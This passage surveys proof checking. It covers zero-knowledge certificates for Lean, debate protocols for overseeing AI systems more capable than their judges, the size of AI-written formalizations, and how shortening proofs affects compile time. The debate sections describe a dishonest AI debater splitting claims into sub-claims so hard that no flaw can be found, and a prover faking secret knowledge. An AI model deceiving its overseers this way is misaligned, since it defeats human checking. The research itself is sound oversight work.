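Some succinct arguments are also zero-knowledge, meaning the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. A company could use one to show that its secret program is safe without publishing the safety proof, which would reveal the source code. Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) built zkPi, the first such system for Lean. It handled 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in mathlib within 4.5 minutes each. It uses a hand-designed circuit for Lean's logic and does not support some features of the language.

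In *microLean and macroLean*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used an existing Lean checker, nanoda, instead of making a circuit by hand. Their macroLean system runs nanoda inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a simulated processor that certifies that it ran a program correctly. A second stage compresses this certificate and hides the proof. The final certificate includes a hash of the checker program and a commitment to the theorem, so a dishonest prover can't swap either. They tested macroLean on three very simple theorems.

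| Theorem | Lean proof | Ordinary check | Making the certificate | Certificate | Verifying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬¬¬A → ¬A | 3 KB | 1.2 ms | 909 s | 4 KB | 292 ms |
| n + 0 = 0 + n | 58 KB | 2.3 ms | 1,144 s | 4 KB | 274 ms |
| n + m = m + n | 61 KB | 2.6 ms | 957 s | 4 KB | 276 ms |

Verifying the certificate takes over a hundred times as long as checking the proof in Lean, so for theorems like these the main benefit is secrecy. The certificate is also much smaller than two of the three Lean proofs, and its size and verification time hardly change from one theorem to another, so a verifier could save a lot of time on a proof that takes Lean minutes to check.

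This saving would require more work from the prover. The compression stage accounts for most of the time in the table, but its running time is fixed. The first stage takes longer for larger proofs, and for n + m = m + n it took 120 seconds, about 46,000 times as long as the ordinary check. If that ratio held for all of mathlib, which the official kernel checks in about 34 minutes, the first stage would take around three years on the same machine.

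A bug in the program that runs inside the virtual machine can also make a valid certificate worthless. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (April 2026) described a false claim that passed verification because of such bugs, which Google has since fixed. The program is therefore part of the trusted base, as a kernel is.

### Two provers and a judge

All of these methods need a computation with precisely defined steps, but some steps in an informal argument depend on a person's judgement. Theorists model this judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the PCP theorem is false for computations that may consult an arbitrary oracle.

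A second prover can get around this problem. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to oversee AI systems that are more capable than their overseers. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides which answer is right.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how many bits the judge has to read. Suppose a circuit of 2²⁰ logic gates, about a million, computes the answer to a question. One debater, Alice, writes down the value of every gate. The other, Bob, names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. If Alice's final answer is wrong, there must be at least one such gate for Bob to name, but there are none if all her values are right. The judge reads 20 bits to identify the gate, one for the value Alice gave it and two for the values of its inputs,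 23 bits in total.

For a circuit of s gates, the judge reads only log s + 3 bits, because Bob has searched the other gates. No debate can do much better, because the judge must read at least log n bits to settle a question whose answer depends on all n bits of the input.

### The doubly-efficient debate theorem

In the original theory of debate, both debaters had unlimited computing power. The 2023 paper asks for protocols that are efficient for the honest debater as well as for the judge. Suppose a computation takes T steps and consults human judgement through questions of length l. The theorem says that there is a debate in which

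- the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps,
- the judge needs on the order of l log T steps, and
- the number of questions put to people is a constant that doesn't depend on T.

The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The protocol is the same as the one with the gates, except that the disputed step may be a question for a person to answer.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. The debaters must accurately predict what people would answer at every step and write out an argument so complete that a person with enough time could check all of it. The protocol also uses cross-examination, in which participants can question separate copies of a debater that don't communicate with each other. This version also assumes that human judgement always gives the same answer to the same question.

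A second theorem allows answers to vary. Suppose an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes a study as flawed. Alice must state how likely a person is to agree with the exclusion, say 3/4. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to many people and compares their answers with Alice's figure. Small errors in these figures could add up over a long computation, so the theorem requires a limit K on the result's sensitivity. If every probability changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer may change by at most Kδ.

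The number of human judgements then grows with K², and the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, which repetition can increase. The saving disappears if K is as large as the square root of T. The constant is also large. Even for K = 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million human judgements to settle one disputed step, though a more careful analysis could presumably lower this number.

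### When nobody can find the flaw

Writing out a complete argument can take too much work. In a recursive debate, Alice instead splits her claim into a few sub-claims, and Bob picks one to dispute. Alice then splits that one, and they repeat this until a person can judge what is left. The method's weakness is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest Alice can split an easy question into sub-claims so difficult that Bob can't tell which one is false, even if both debaters know that one of them must be.

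*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task from finding the flaw to estimating how likely each sub-claim is to be true. Alice then has to pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If she can't find the flaw either, she can't reliably beat his estimates, so Bob wins on average with an effort comparable to hers. However, Alice can win only with stable arguments, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims don't overturn the conclusion. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem's proof wrong, and a July 2026 revision corrected the error.

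*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for every question, whereas the earlier protocol gave one only on average. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob checks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a lie. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single lie could make a false claim appear true, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive.

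If each paper's reliability depends on 99 further sub-claims, and each of those on another 99, the bottom level has 970,299 sub-claims. Bob has at least a 1/64 chance per run of following a lie down to that level, so he catches Alice with 99% probability in 293 runs. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can be better at finding a flawed sub-claim by more than a constant factor.

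These theorems assume that the debaters play well, and only experiments can test whether they do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of oversight methods in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and AI system, but every method did worse as the system grew stronger.

### One prover, and secrets

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, at least one of them truthful. They show that one prover is enough if the result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human answers change. The verifier then needs on the order of 1/ε human judgements, or around a hundred if ε is 1%, however many the full computation uses. Some limit on how much the result depends on individual answers is unavoidable, because if one changed answer can flip the result, a verifier with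 a single prover may have to check every answer. The single-prover method also relies on cryptographic assumptions.

Checking is harder still when the evidence must stay hidden from the verifier. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that some computations with an oracle have no zero-knowledge check, even if the verifier can run for as long as the computation itself takes. Their example is a table of random bits with 2ᵐ rows and m columns. Each row stands for a possible secret, such as the structure of a new drug, and each column stands for a laboratory test. The prover claims to know a row of zeros, which represents a molecule that passes every test.

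A dishonest prover can pick any row and behave as if it contained only zeros. The verifier can expose the lie only by looking up a bit in that row, which requires knowing the row's secret label. So a protocol that catches dishonest provers must also lead the verifier to an honest prover's secret. The result extends to debate, even if only the honest debater knows the secret.

The obstacle disappears if whoever answers the oracle's questions signs each answer digitally. The prover can then show that it holds valid signatures without revealing the questions. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this allows a fast zero-knowledge check of every computation of this kind, assuming secure hash functions. The verifier has to trust the laboratory or the doctor who signs, but doesn't need an honest opponent for the prover or a result that tolerates errors.

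## How large proofs written by language models are

Most checking methods take longer on larger proofs, and language models now write very large ones. Their proofs of competition problems may fill a page or two, but one formalization from October 2026 has 43.1 million lines.

### From single problems to whole theories

*ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) measures proofs by the prover Goedel-Prover-V2 in tokens, the names, numbers and symbols that make up Lean source. The 194 proofs from MiniF2F averaged 334 tokens, and the 75 from PutnamBench averaged 1,468. Gu and colleagues collected these proofs to shorten them. The sets contain only problems that the prover solved, so the averages are a poor guide to proof lengths for harder problems. Another prover, Seed-Prover, wrote a 4,357-line proof for problem 1 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

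In 2026, AI agents began to formalize major theorems together with the background theory those theorems need. The library by Lu and colleagues covers a hundred-page proof from quantum complexity theory. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that a system called FormaTheoria formalized four theorems about finite groups. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (Chow, Liao and Qin, 2026) covers Richard Hamilton's 1982 result about three-dimensional spaces with positive curvature. In *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture*, Zhang, Delaval and colleagues (2026) formalized the proof that every closed three-dimensional space in which all loops can shrink to a point is a sphere. That proof relies on a method that Hamilton introduced with his 1982 result.

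Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes an eleven-day run in which agents based on the model Claude proved the theorem. The largest project is the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce the Lean version.

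| Subject | Lines of Lean | What the count covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of MIP\*=RE | 126,367 | The whole library | Lu and colleagues |
| Four theorems on finite groups | over 994,000 | Work based on 1,037 pages of literature | 韩 |
| Hamilton's theorem | 1,945,081 | Includes 57,317 lines copied from outside the project | Chow and colleagues |
| Poincaré conjecture | about 2.8 million | No comments, and only what the final theorem needs | Zhang and colleagues |
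| Fermat's Last Theorem | about 13 million | Includes about 2.5 million lines of generated boilerplate | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's library | 26 million | 524 separate projects | Aryal |
| Finite simple groups | about 43.1 million | The whole project | Axiom |

These figures cover different kinds of work and follow different counting rules, so they don't form a growth law. A competition proof answers one question using an existing library, a formalization of a major theorem has to build much of its own library, and OpenAI's collection contains hundreds of unrelated projects. Human teams also wrote large formalizations before 2026, although in other proof assistants. Lu and colleagues cite over 150,000 lines for the Feit–Thompson theorem on finite groups and over 500,000 for the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres.

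The recent projects are large mainly because they contain many separate results. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues count 2.05 million declarations (named items such as theorems or definitions), averaging about 21 lines each. In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) count 254,173 declarations in mathlib's 2.36 million lines, an average of about nine lines each. The classification is about 18 times as long as mathlib because it has eight times as many declarations and they are, on average, a little over twice as long.

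### Formal against informal length

The de Bruijn factor is the size of a formal proof divided by the size of the informal proof it is based on. It is named after N. G. de Bruijn, who created Automath, one of the earliest systems for formal proofs. To measure it, people usually extract the informal proof as plain text and compress both files before comparing their sizes, which reduces the effect of blank lines and file formats.

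*A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), which describes this procedure, calls a factor of 4 typical and 10 not unusual. *Thinking Machines* (2025) gives 5 to 10 as a common estimate. The union-closed formalization has a factor slightly below 1, even though 53 of its 240 lines prove facts left out of the paper it formalizes. The factor is low partly because the formalization could build on background theory that was already formalized, and Isabelle's automation filled in many steps. The paper's literature review and bibliography also lower the factor, because they count toward the paper's length.

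Gu and colleagues found that Seed-Prover's IMO proof has 16 times as many characters as its informal counterpart. This ratio is not quite a de Bruijn factor because they did not compress the files, and compression would shrink a repetitive proof more than a varied one.

For whole theories, one can only make a crude estimate in lines per page. FormaTheoria's output has about 960 lines for each page of its sources, the library by Lu and colleagues about 1,260, and the formalization of the classification of finite simple groups about 2,870. If a printed page has 45 lines, these formalizations have about 21, 28 and 64 times as many lines as their sources. These ratios can't be compared directly with the usual factor of 4, because a line of Lean is often shorter than a line of print and the formalizations include background that the printed pages omit.

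That background can be very long. Zhang and colleagues followed a book on the Poincaré conjecture that mentions, in an opening footnote, a classical result about smooth structures. Their formalization of that result, with its supporting theory, has about 650,000 lines. A language model classified about 48% of the whole source as background theory and shared infrastructure. If mathlib had already contained this material, the source for the same proof would have been about half as long.

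### Proof size, statement size and difficulty

Proofs of harder theorems tend to be longer. *RLMEval* (2025) tested provers on theorems from six Lean projects and found that average human proof length was a good indicator of a project's difficulty. Nearly all of the models' successful proofs were longer than the human ones. The models mainly solved theorems that have a short proof, so the average length of their successful proofs leaves out the theorems most likely to need a long one.

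The amount of extra length depends on the prover. *TheoremBench* (2026) plots the average length of each model's successful proofs against the length of the reference proof. For DeepSeek's prover and the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2, most of these averages are well above the reference length. A version of Kimina-Prover stayed closer to it. Here too, a model may seem concise because it solved only easy theorems, so the comparison should also include how many problems each model solved.

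*FVSpec* (2026) looked at statements instead of proofs. It turns tests of real software into Lean problems and rates their difficulty using a small model's prediction of whether an agent would find a proof. Problems rated harder tend to have longer Lean files. The ratings have some value, because three stronger models solved an average of 70% of a sample of problems rated easy and 49% of a sample rated hard.

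The length of a statement can't predict the length of its proof in general. If it gave a computable upper bound, a program could search every proof up to that length and decide whether a given statement of first-order logic is provable, which no program can do for all statements.

Even for a simple family of theorems, how proof size grows with problem size depends on the unit of measurement. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses a puzzle about n statements in a circle, where if any two neighbours have the same truth value, then all n statements are true. If n is odd, all the statements must be true, because true and false can't alternate around a circle with an odd number of places. The size of the proofs grows in proportion to n. But the theorem, written out without abbreviations, contains n² + 3n occurrences of variables, which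 is 40 for n = 5 and 10,504 for n = 101. A proof that contains the theorem must have at least that many symbols, so the linear growth must refer to a count such as lines.

In human-written libraries, many theorems have statements that are longer than their proofs. Asher and Pellegrino compared mathlib and two other human-written libraries with four written by AI systems. The median statement had 31 to 35 tokens in the human-written libraries and 44 to 49 in the AI-written ones. The median proof had 10 to 17 tokens in the human-written libraries and 22 to 49 in the AI-written ones. After compression, the proofs took up 1.0 to 1.7 times as much space as the statements in the human-written libraries and 1.3 to 2.2 times as much in the AI-written ones.

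### Why the proofs are long

A prover trained by reinforcement learning usually earns the same reward for any correct proof, whatever its length. Gu and colleagues say this is why the proofs are full of redundant steps and use powerful tactics where a simple step would do. Their shortening system removed 87% of the average MiniF2F proof, which shows that much of the text was unnecessary.

Repairing a failed proof tends to make it longer. Gu and colleagues had Goedel-Prover-V2 use Lean's error messages to fix failed attempts at simplifying proofs. On PutnamBench, most of the repaired proofs were longer than the originals. On MiniF2F, the successful repairs averaged 644 tokens, compared with 334 for the original proofs. The two averages weight the problems differently, and long proofs probably count for more in the repair average because attempts to simplify them fail more often.

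Models also write out steps that a tool could do by itself. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) compared proofs for 688 tasks in Verus, a program verifier for Rust. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added a median of 24 lines of proof, while human experts added 9. The model couldn't predict which properties Verus and its solver could prove without hints, so it included hints as a precaution.

A proof with a short source text can still produce a large proof term. For instance, the tactic `omega` proves facts about whole numbers that involve addition and comparison. It takes one word to call, but it writes a complete certificate into the proof term, which can be long and repetitive. Aryal found that OpenAI's proofs call such automation in 21% of cases and mathlib's in 4%. The resulting certificates account for 32% of the steps in OpenAI's proof terms and 9% of those in mathlib's.

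Agents working on a whole library can also duplicate one another's work when each sees only part of the code. Lu and colleagues had to consolidate duplicate constructions and remove abandoned proof attempts. About 400,000 of the roughly 3.2 million lines originally in the Poincaré formalization were unnecessary for the final theorem.

Asher and Pellegrino found other signs of limited reuse. AI-written proofs contained 0.81 to 3.22 intermediate claims per theorem, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in the human-written libraries. Other proofs cannot use these claims. In the AI-written libraries, 14% to 37% of declarations were private, which prevents other files from using them, compared with at most about 4% in the human-written libraries.

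Mathlib's contributors keep an archive of one-off proofs outside the main library. These human-written proofs contain 0.89 intermediate claims per theorem, the same rate as in Tau Ceti, a 6.5-million-line AI-written library. A one-off purpose may therefore explain Tau Ceti's many intermediate claims, but it doesn't explain its many private declarations, since only 3.3% of the archive's declarations are private.

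### Measuring whether lemmas earn their place

An intermediate claim can shorten a proof, as earlier sections showed, or it can just take up space. Aryal measured which happens in practice. He chose OpenAI projects at random from the 524 in the library and compiled 96 of them, with about 36,000 theorems, against the same version of mathlib OpenAI had used. He compared them with mathlib and with human research code from two projects, one on Carleson's theorem about Fourier series and one on turning a sphere inside out. The study also includes three smaller AI-written collections, which cover sphere packing, the 2025 Putnam competition and the 2025 IMO.

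For a proof π, let |π| be the number of nodes in its proof term, counted as a tree. Let |π_cf| be its size after the removal of every cut, and let |π_opt| be its size if only those of the author's cuts remain that save space. Aryal defines three quantities:

- cut compression, κ = log₂(|π_cf| / |π|)
- compressibility, χ = log₂(|π_cf| / |π_opt|)
- redundancy, ρ = log₂(|π| / |π_opt|)

It follows that κ = χ − ρ, measured in bits, where one bit is a factor of two. If κ is negative, the proof is larger with its lemmas than without them.

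These quantities don't account for repeated pieces that the author never turned into lemmas. Aryal therefore also computes |π_G|, the size of a version of the proof that names every repeated piece for which a name saves space. This gives the available compression, χ_lb = log₂(|π_cf| / |π_G|). To find the share of available compression realized in a collection, he divides the sum of χ over all its proofs by the sum of χ_lb. The method doesn't always find the smallest possible version, so the true share may be lower.

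For example, a proof might have a main argument of 20 nodes, a 10-node claim used twice, another 10-node claim used once, and a 10-node piece that the author wrote out three times. As before, a named claim adds one extra node for the name and one for each use.

| Part of the proof | As written | No cuts | Best choice of the author's cuts | All useful names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main argument | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
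| Claim used twice | 13 | 20 | 13 | 13 |
| Claim used once | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Piece written out three times | 30 | 30 | 30 | 14 |
| Total | 75 | 80 | 73 | 57 |

κ is log₂(80/75), or about 0.09 bits, χ is log₂(80/73), or about 0.13 bits, and ρ is log₂(75/73), or about 0.04 bits. The available compression is log₂(80/57), or about 0.49 bits, of which the author achieved 0.13, or 27%.

Aryal applied these measures to all proofs with at least ten steps.

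| Collection | Proofs | Share with a cut | Share larger with their cuts | Mean χ (bits) | Mean ρ (bits) | Mean χ_lb (bits) | Realized share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mathlib | 143,448 | 17% | 13% | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 73% |
| Human research | 3,195 | 33% | 26% | 0.063 | 0.028 | 0.105 | 61% |
| OpenAI | 25,928 | 47% | 40% | 0.035 | 0.071 | 0.115 | 31% |
| Sphere packing | 3,553 | 54% | 50% | 0.022 | 0.188 | 0.162 | 14% |
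| Putnam | 353 | 73% | 67% | 0.056 | 0.174 | 0.186 | 30% |
| IMO | 29 | 69% | 55% | 0.056 | 0.159 | 0.173 | 33% |

OpenAI's proofs include many lemmas that don't shorten them and leave out many that would. Almost all of the redundancy comes from claims used exactly once, which also make up 74% of the cuts in mathlib.

Lemmas have little effect on the size of these proofs. The average κ of OpenAI's proofs is 0.035 − 0.071 = −0.036 bits, so their lemmas make them about 2.5% larger on a geometric average. Mathlib's lemmas make its proofs about 1% smaller. Removing the useless names and adding the useful ones would shrink OpenAI's proofs by about 10% and mathlib's by about 2%, again on a geometric average. These changes would halve the size of only 1.1% of OpenAI's proofs and 0.1% of mathlib's. Poor use of lemmas therefore can't explain why AI-written proofs are several times longer than they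 need to be.

### What automation explains

Across projects, the median number of steps per theorem is 18.5 in mathlib, 27.0 in OpenAI's library and 29.0 in human research code. OpenAI's proofs are typically longer than those in mathlib, which is a polished library, but no longer than those people write for research.

To see how much of the rest is due to automated tactics, Aryal repeated the comparison using only proofs that call no automation. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen OpenAI project scores higher than a randomly chosen mathlib project, so 0.5 means no difference.

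| Measure | All proofs | No automation |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per theorem | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Intermediate claims per 100 steps | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Unused hypotheses | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Redundancy ρ | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Compressibility χ | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Realized share | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Aryal concludes that OpenAI's proofs are longer mostly because they call more automation, though 0.73 still leaves some difference in length. The redundant claims are unrelated to automation. The slight difference in compressibility disappears when automation is excluded, because the repetition was inside the certificates.

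Without automation, the gap in realized share shrinks. The share is then 86% in mathlib, 82% in human research code, 55% in OpenAI's library and 33% in the sphere-packing proofs. The comparison over all proofs was unfair to OpenAI because an author can't name a repeated piece inside a certificate generated by a tactic. Proof size doesn't explain the gap. When Aryal grouped all the proofs by size, mathlib had the higher share in every group from 30 nodes upwards.

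Aryal also compared the kinds of steps that proofs use, such as applying transitivity to two equations, regardless of what the equations are about. By a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, OpenAI's projects were 280 bits from mathlib's. Random samples of mathlib projects were typically 49 bits from the rest of mathlib, so OpenAI's distance was 5.8 times what chance would produce. Counting each certificate as a single step reduced the distance to 182 bits, or 3.7 times the chance level. The same change reduced the distance for human research code from 1.8 times the chance level to 1.1 times, which is within the range of chance.

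With 94 projects, OpenAI's named lemmas, which other theorems can cite, did not save significantly more space than mathlib's, although they had seemed to after 67 projects. Among proofs without redundancy, OpenAI's were less predictable than mathlib's under a statistical model of mathlib's proofs. OpenAI's steps had early on seemed just as predictable as mathlib's because redundant claims are easy to predict.

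The measuring program also needed correcting. According to a theorem about cut elimination, removing a cut can create new cuts only if the removed cut has rank 1 or higher. In the first test, more than half of the relevant mathlib proofs seemed to violate this. Aryal traced the violations to errors in how the program read definitions and substitutions, and after several corrections every proof was consistent with the theorem.

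Mathlib is an unusual standard of comparison because its reviewers shorten proofs and enforce a house style, and its lemmas are general so that other people can use them. A change of tools can also look like a difference between authors. Mathlib recently replaced `omega` with a tactic that does the same job, and treating the two as different would have raised OpenAI's distance from 280 to 316 bits. Subject matter may also account for some of the distance, because Aryal didn't compare the kinds of steps within separate areas of mathematics.

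Redundancy and realized share avoid some of these problems because they compare each proof with other versions of itself, but they still depend on which proofs compile. The smaller AI-written collections used older versions of Lean, and moving them to a common version lost 20% of the sphere-packing theorems, 11% of the Putnam theorems and 67% of the IMO theorems. Long proofs are more likely to break, so the remaining proofs are probably shorter on average than those in the original collections. The human research code comes from only 11 compiled projects in two efforts, so its figures are much less certain than those for mathlib.

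## Does shortening an AI-written proof make it faster to check

Lean usually compiles an AI-written proof faster after someone shortens it, but a few proofs become many times slower. A single short tactic can start a long search that a longer proof largely avoids by writing out the steps.

### How ProofOptimizer shortens proofs

Gu and colleagues trained ProofOptimizer, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to rewrite Lean proofs in fewer tokens. Their count excludes the theorem statement, comments and line breaks. A name counts as one token however long it is, so shortening names does not lower the count.

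Suitable pairs of long and short proofs were scarce, so Gu and colleagues generated their own training data. They had a model turn written solutions into Lean outlines with gaps in place of the details, then made each gap a separate theorem. This gave 518,000 theorems. They removed those that standard tactics could prove, which left 307,000. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 145,000 of these, and they used its proofs as the ones to shorten.

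In each of three training rounds, the model wrote four new versions of every proof, and Lean rejected the invalid ones. The model then trained on the shortest valid version if it was at least 20% shorter than the original. Gu and colleagues also trained a variant by reinforcement learning, with the relative reduction in length as its reward. With one attempt per proof, this variant removed an average of 64% of each MiniF2F proof, compared with 49% for the model trained without reinforcement learning. But the variant's attempts were less varied, and with 32 attempts per proof it removed slightly less than the other model.

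To shorten a proof as far as possible, Gu and colleagues first delete tactics that Lean reports as having no effect. The model then writes 64 new versions, and the shortest valid one becomes the starting point for the next round. After six such rounds and two more with 1,024 versions each, the mean length had fallen from 334 to 75 tokens on MiniF2F (78%) and from 1,468 to 811 on PutnamBench (45%). The average reduction per proof was larger, at 87.9% and 57.2%, because short proofs shrank by a larger fraction than long ones.

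Shorter proofs may also make better training data. A model trained on shortened proofs did about 2% better on MiniF2F than one trained on the original proofs of the same theorems.

### Most proofs get faster, and a few get much slower

Gu and colleagues measured compile time, which includes elaboration and the kernel's check but not importing libraries. The table shows how many proofs became faster by more than the given factor. For the second row, the system kept the version with the fewest heartbeats in each round instead of the shortest.

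| Proofs | Total | Over 1.1 times faster | Over 1.5 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F, selected by length | 194 | 114 | 56 |
| MiniF2F, selected by heartbeats | 194 | 138 | 81 |
| PutnamBench, selected by length | 75 | 50 | 22 |

One proof compiles faster because the model removed unnecessary hints. The original proof of an inequality from the 1983 IMO gave the tactic `nlinarith` 18 hints, and the shortened proof gives it six. The tactic multiplies facts in pairs, so the hints alone now produce 21 products instead of 171. Compile time fell from 5.57 to 1.20 seconds.

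Other deletions save almost no time. Removing the tactics that had no effect shortened the average MiniF2F proof by 9.2% but reduced its heartbeats by only 0.2%. On PutnamBench, the reductions were 7.4% and 0.7%.

The results for Seed-Prover's long proofs from the 2025 IMO were also mixed.

| Problem | Tokens before | Tokens after | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,478 | 20,506 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 16,377 | 7,907 | 1.02 |
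| 4 | 29,147 | 14,531 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 1.81 |

Shortening the proof of problem 3 removed more than half its tokens but hardly changed its compile time. Shortening took about 3,000 GPU hours per problem, which the saved compile time alone could not justify.

A shortened proof can take longer to compile if it replaces reasoning with brute force. One MiniF2F problem is to prove that m + n is at least 72 if m and n have greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112. The original proof considers each value of m up to 71, rules out 69 of them with a quick arithmetic check, and tries every n only for the other two. The shortened proof omits the quick check and tries about 5,000 pairs, which raises compile time from 4.87 to 74.63 seconds. In another case, the original proof uses a formula for the terms of a sum, while the shortened one writes out all 98 terms, raising compile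 time from 0.91 to 10.84 seconds.

Selecting by heartbeats eliminated these slow cases on MiniF2F, but the proofs were longer, averaging 96 tokens instead of 75. On PutnamBench, it halved the mean number of heartbeats, from 221,000 to 111,000, while the mean length rose from 811 tokens to 904. The model was trained only to write short proofs, so a model trained on heartbeats might find faster ones.

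### Choosing strategies by their effect on compile time

*Lean Refactor* (May 2026) describes a system that leaves the language model unchanged and gives it different advice depending on the goal. The advice comes from a bank of 9,237 strategies, which the researchers extracted from more than 200,000 pairs of long and short proofs. Each entry explains when and how to use a strategy and gives an example. It also records the strategy's median effect on compile time and the Lean versions in which all its shortened proofs compile.

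If the user wants the shortest proof, the system retrieves the strategies that best match parts of the code. If the user wants a proof that compiles quickly, it retrieves a larger set of matches and ranks them by the compile time they saved in the past. If the user wants a proof for a particular version of Lean, it leaves out strategies not known to work in that version. A general-purpose model, usually Gemini 3 Flash in the tests, then plans a change, makes it and repairs any errors, with at most 30 calls per theorem.

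When the goal was to shorten proofs, the system removed 88.4% of the average MiniF2F proof and 70.4% of the average PutnamBench proof. Both results beat ProofOptimizer's, but the computing budgets are hard to compare because ProofOptimizer sampled 2,432 versions of each proof from a small model, while this system made at most 30 calls to a much more capable one.

*Lean Refactor* found only a weak correlation between proof length and compile time. Gu and colleagues had described length and heartbeats as generally correlated. Both are compatible with longer proofs generally taking more time, but length is a poor guide to the compile time of a single proof.

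The table shows compile-time savings, including a new measurement of ProofOptimizer's shortest proofs. Negative numbers mean that proofs became slower.

| Benchmark | Method | Mean relative saving | Mean saving in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F | ProofOptimizer, selected by length | −12.89% | 0.97 |
| MiniF2F | *Lean Refactor*, no strategies | 26.56% | 3.02 |
| MiniF2F | Strategies chosen for length | −103.98% | 1.46 |
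| MiniF2F | Strategies ranked by compile time | 30.17% | 3.14 |
| PutnamBench | ProofOptimizer, selected by length | 21.14% | 8.16 |
| PutnamBench | *Lean Refactor*, no strategies | 36.32% | 7.05 |
| PutnamBench | Strategies chosen for length | 37.11% | 8.97 |
| PutnamBench | Strategies ranked by compile time | 42.62% | 10.01 |

Ranking by compile time gave the best result on both benchmarks. On MiniF2F, however, it was only slightly better than using no strategies, and most of its advantage over the length setting came from avoiding strategies that shorten a proof but make it much slower to compile.

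### How proofs can be slower on average and still save time

With strategies chosen for length, the ratio of new to old compile time for MiniF2F proofs averaged about 2, yet compile time fell by an average of 1.46 seconds per proof. Two invented proofs show how both can be true.

| | Before | After | Relative saving | Seconds saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof A | 10 s | 6 s | 40% | 4 |
| Proof B | 0.4 s | 1.4 s | −250% | −1 |
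| Mean | 5.2 s | 3.7 s | −105% | 1.5 |

Proof B takes only one second longer to compile, but that increase is two and a half times its original compile time. The mean of the percentages gives both proofs equal weight, so B's −250% outweighs A's 40%. The mean in seconds gives more weight to slow proofs, where there is more time to save.

Percentage savings also give slowdowns more weight than speedups. A proof that becomes ten times faster has a saving of 90%, while one that becomes ten times slower has a saving of −900%. Gu and colleagues' two slow examples have savings of about −1,432% and −1,091%. If the new measurement included the same two versions and found similar ratios, together they would lower the mean over 194 proofs by 13 percentage points, about the size of ProofOptimizer's entire negative result in the table.

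The signs can also differ the other way round. On 45 theorems from a human-led project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, the system without strategies reduced heartbeats by an average of 0.37% per proof but increased the average number of heartbeats per proof by 946. Increases on a few proofs that need many heartbeats can cancel the reductions on many proofs that need few.

The total or mean compile time in seconds is the right measure for someone who has to compile every proof. Counting the proofs that get faster, as Gu and colleagues did, or taking the median is a better way to tell whether a typical proof gets faster.

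The gains were smaller on research code. *Lean Refactor* tested 45 theorems from each of four projects and measured heartbeats instead of compile time. Refactoring for length shortened proofs by 20% to 34% on average, but the mean relative number of heartbeats rose in two of the projects, by 14% and 22%. When strategies were ranked by compile time, heartbeats fell in all four projects, by 3% to 11%.

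### A long proof that compiles 20 times faster

*Lean Refactor* compares two proofs of a MiniF2F problem called `amc12_2001_p21`. It concerns natural numbers a, b, c and d whose product is 8!, or 40,320, and which satisfy

ab + a + b = 524, bc + b + c = 146 and cd + c + d = 104.

The task is to prove that a − d = 10.

The short proof takes a few lines. It shows that b is at most 525, splits into one case for each possible b, and runs the simplifier and then `nlinarith` on the cases. Lean therefore runs slow tactics on hundreds of cases, almost all of which are impossible.

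The long proof has over 130 lines and starts by adding 1 to both sides of each equation, which makes the left sides factorise:

(a + 1)(b + 1) = 525, (b + 1)(c + 1) = 147 and (c + 1)(d + 1) = 105.

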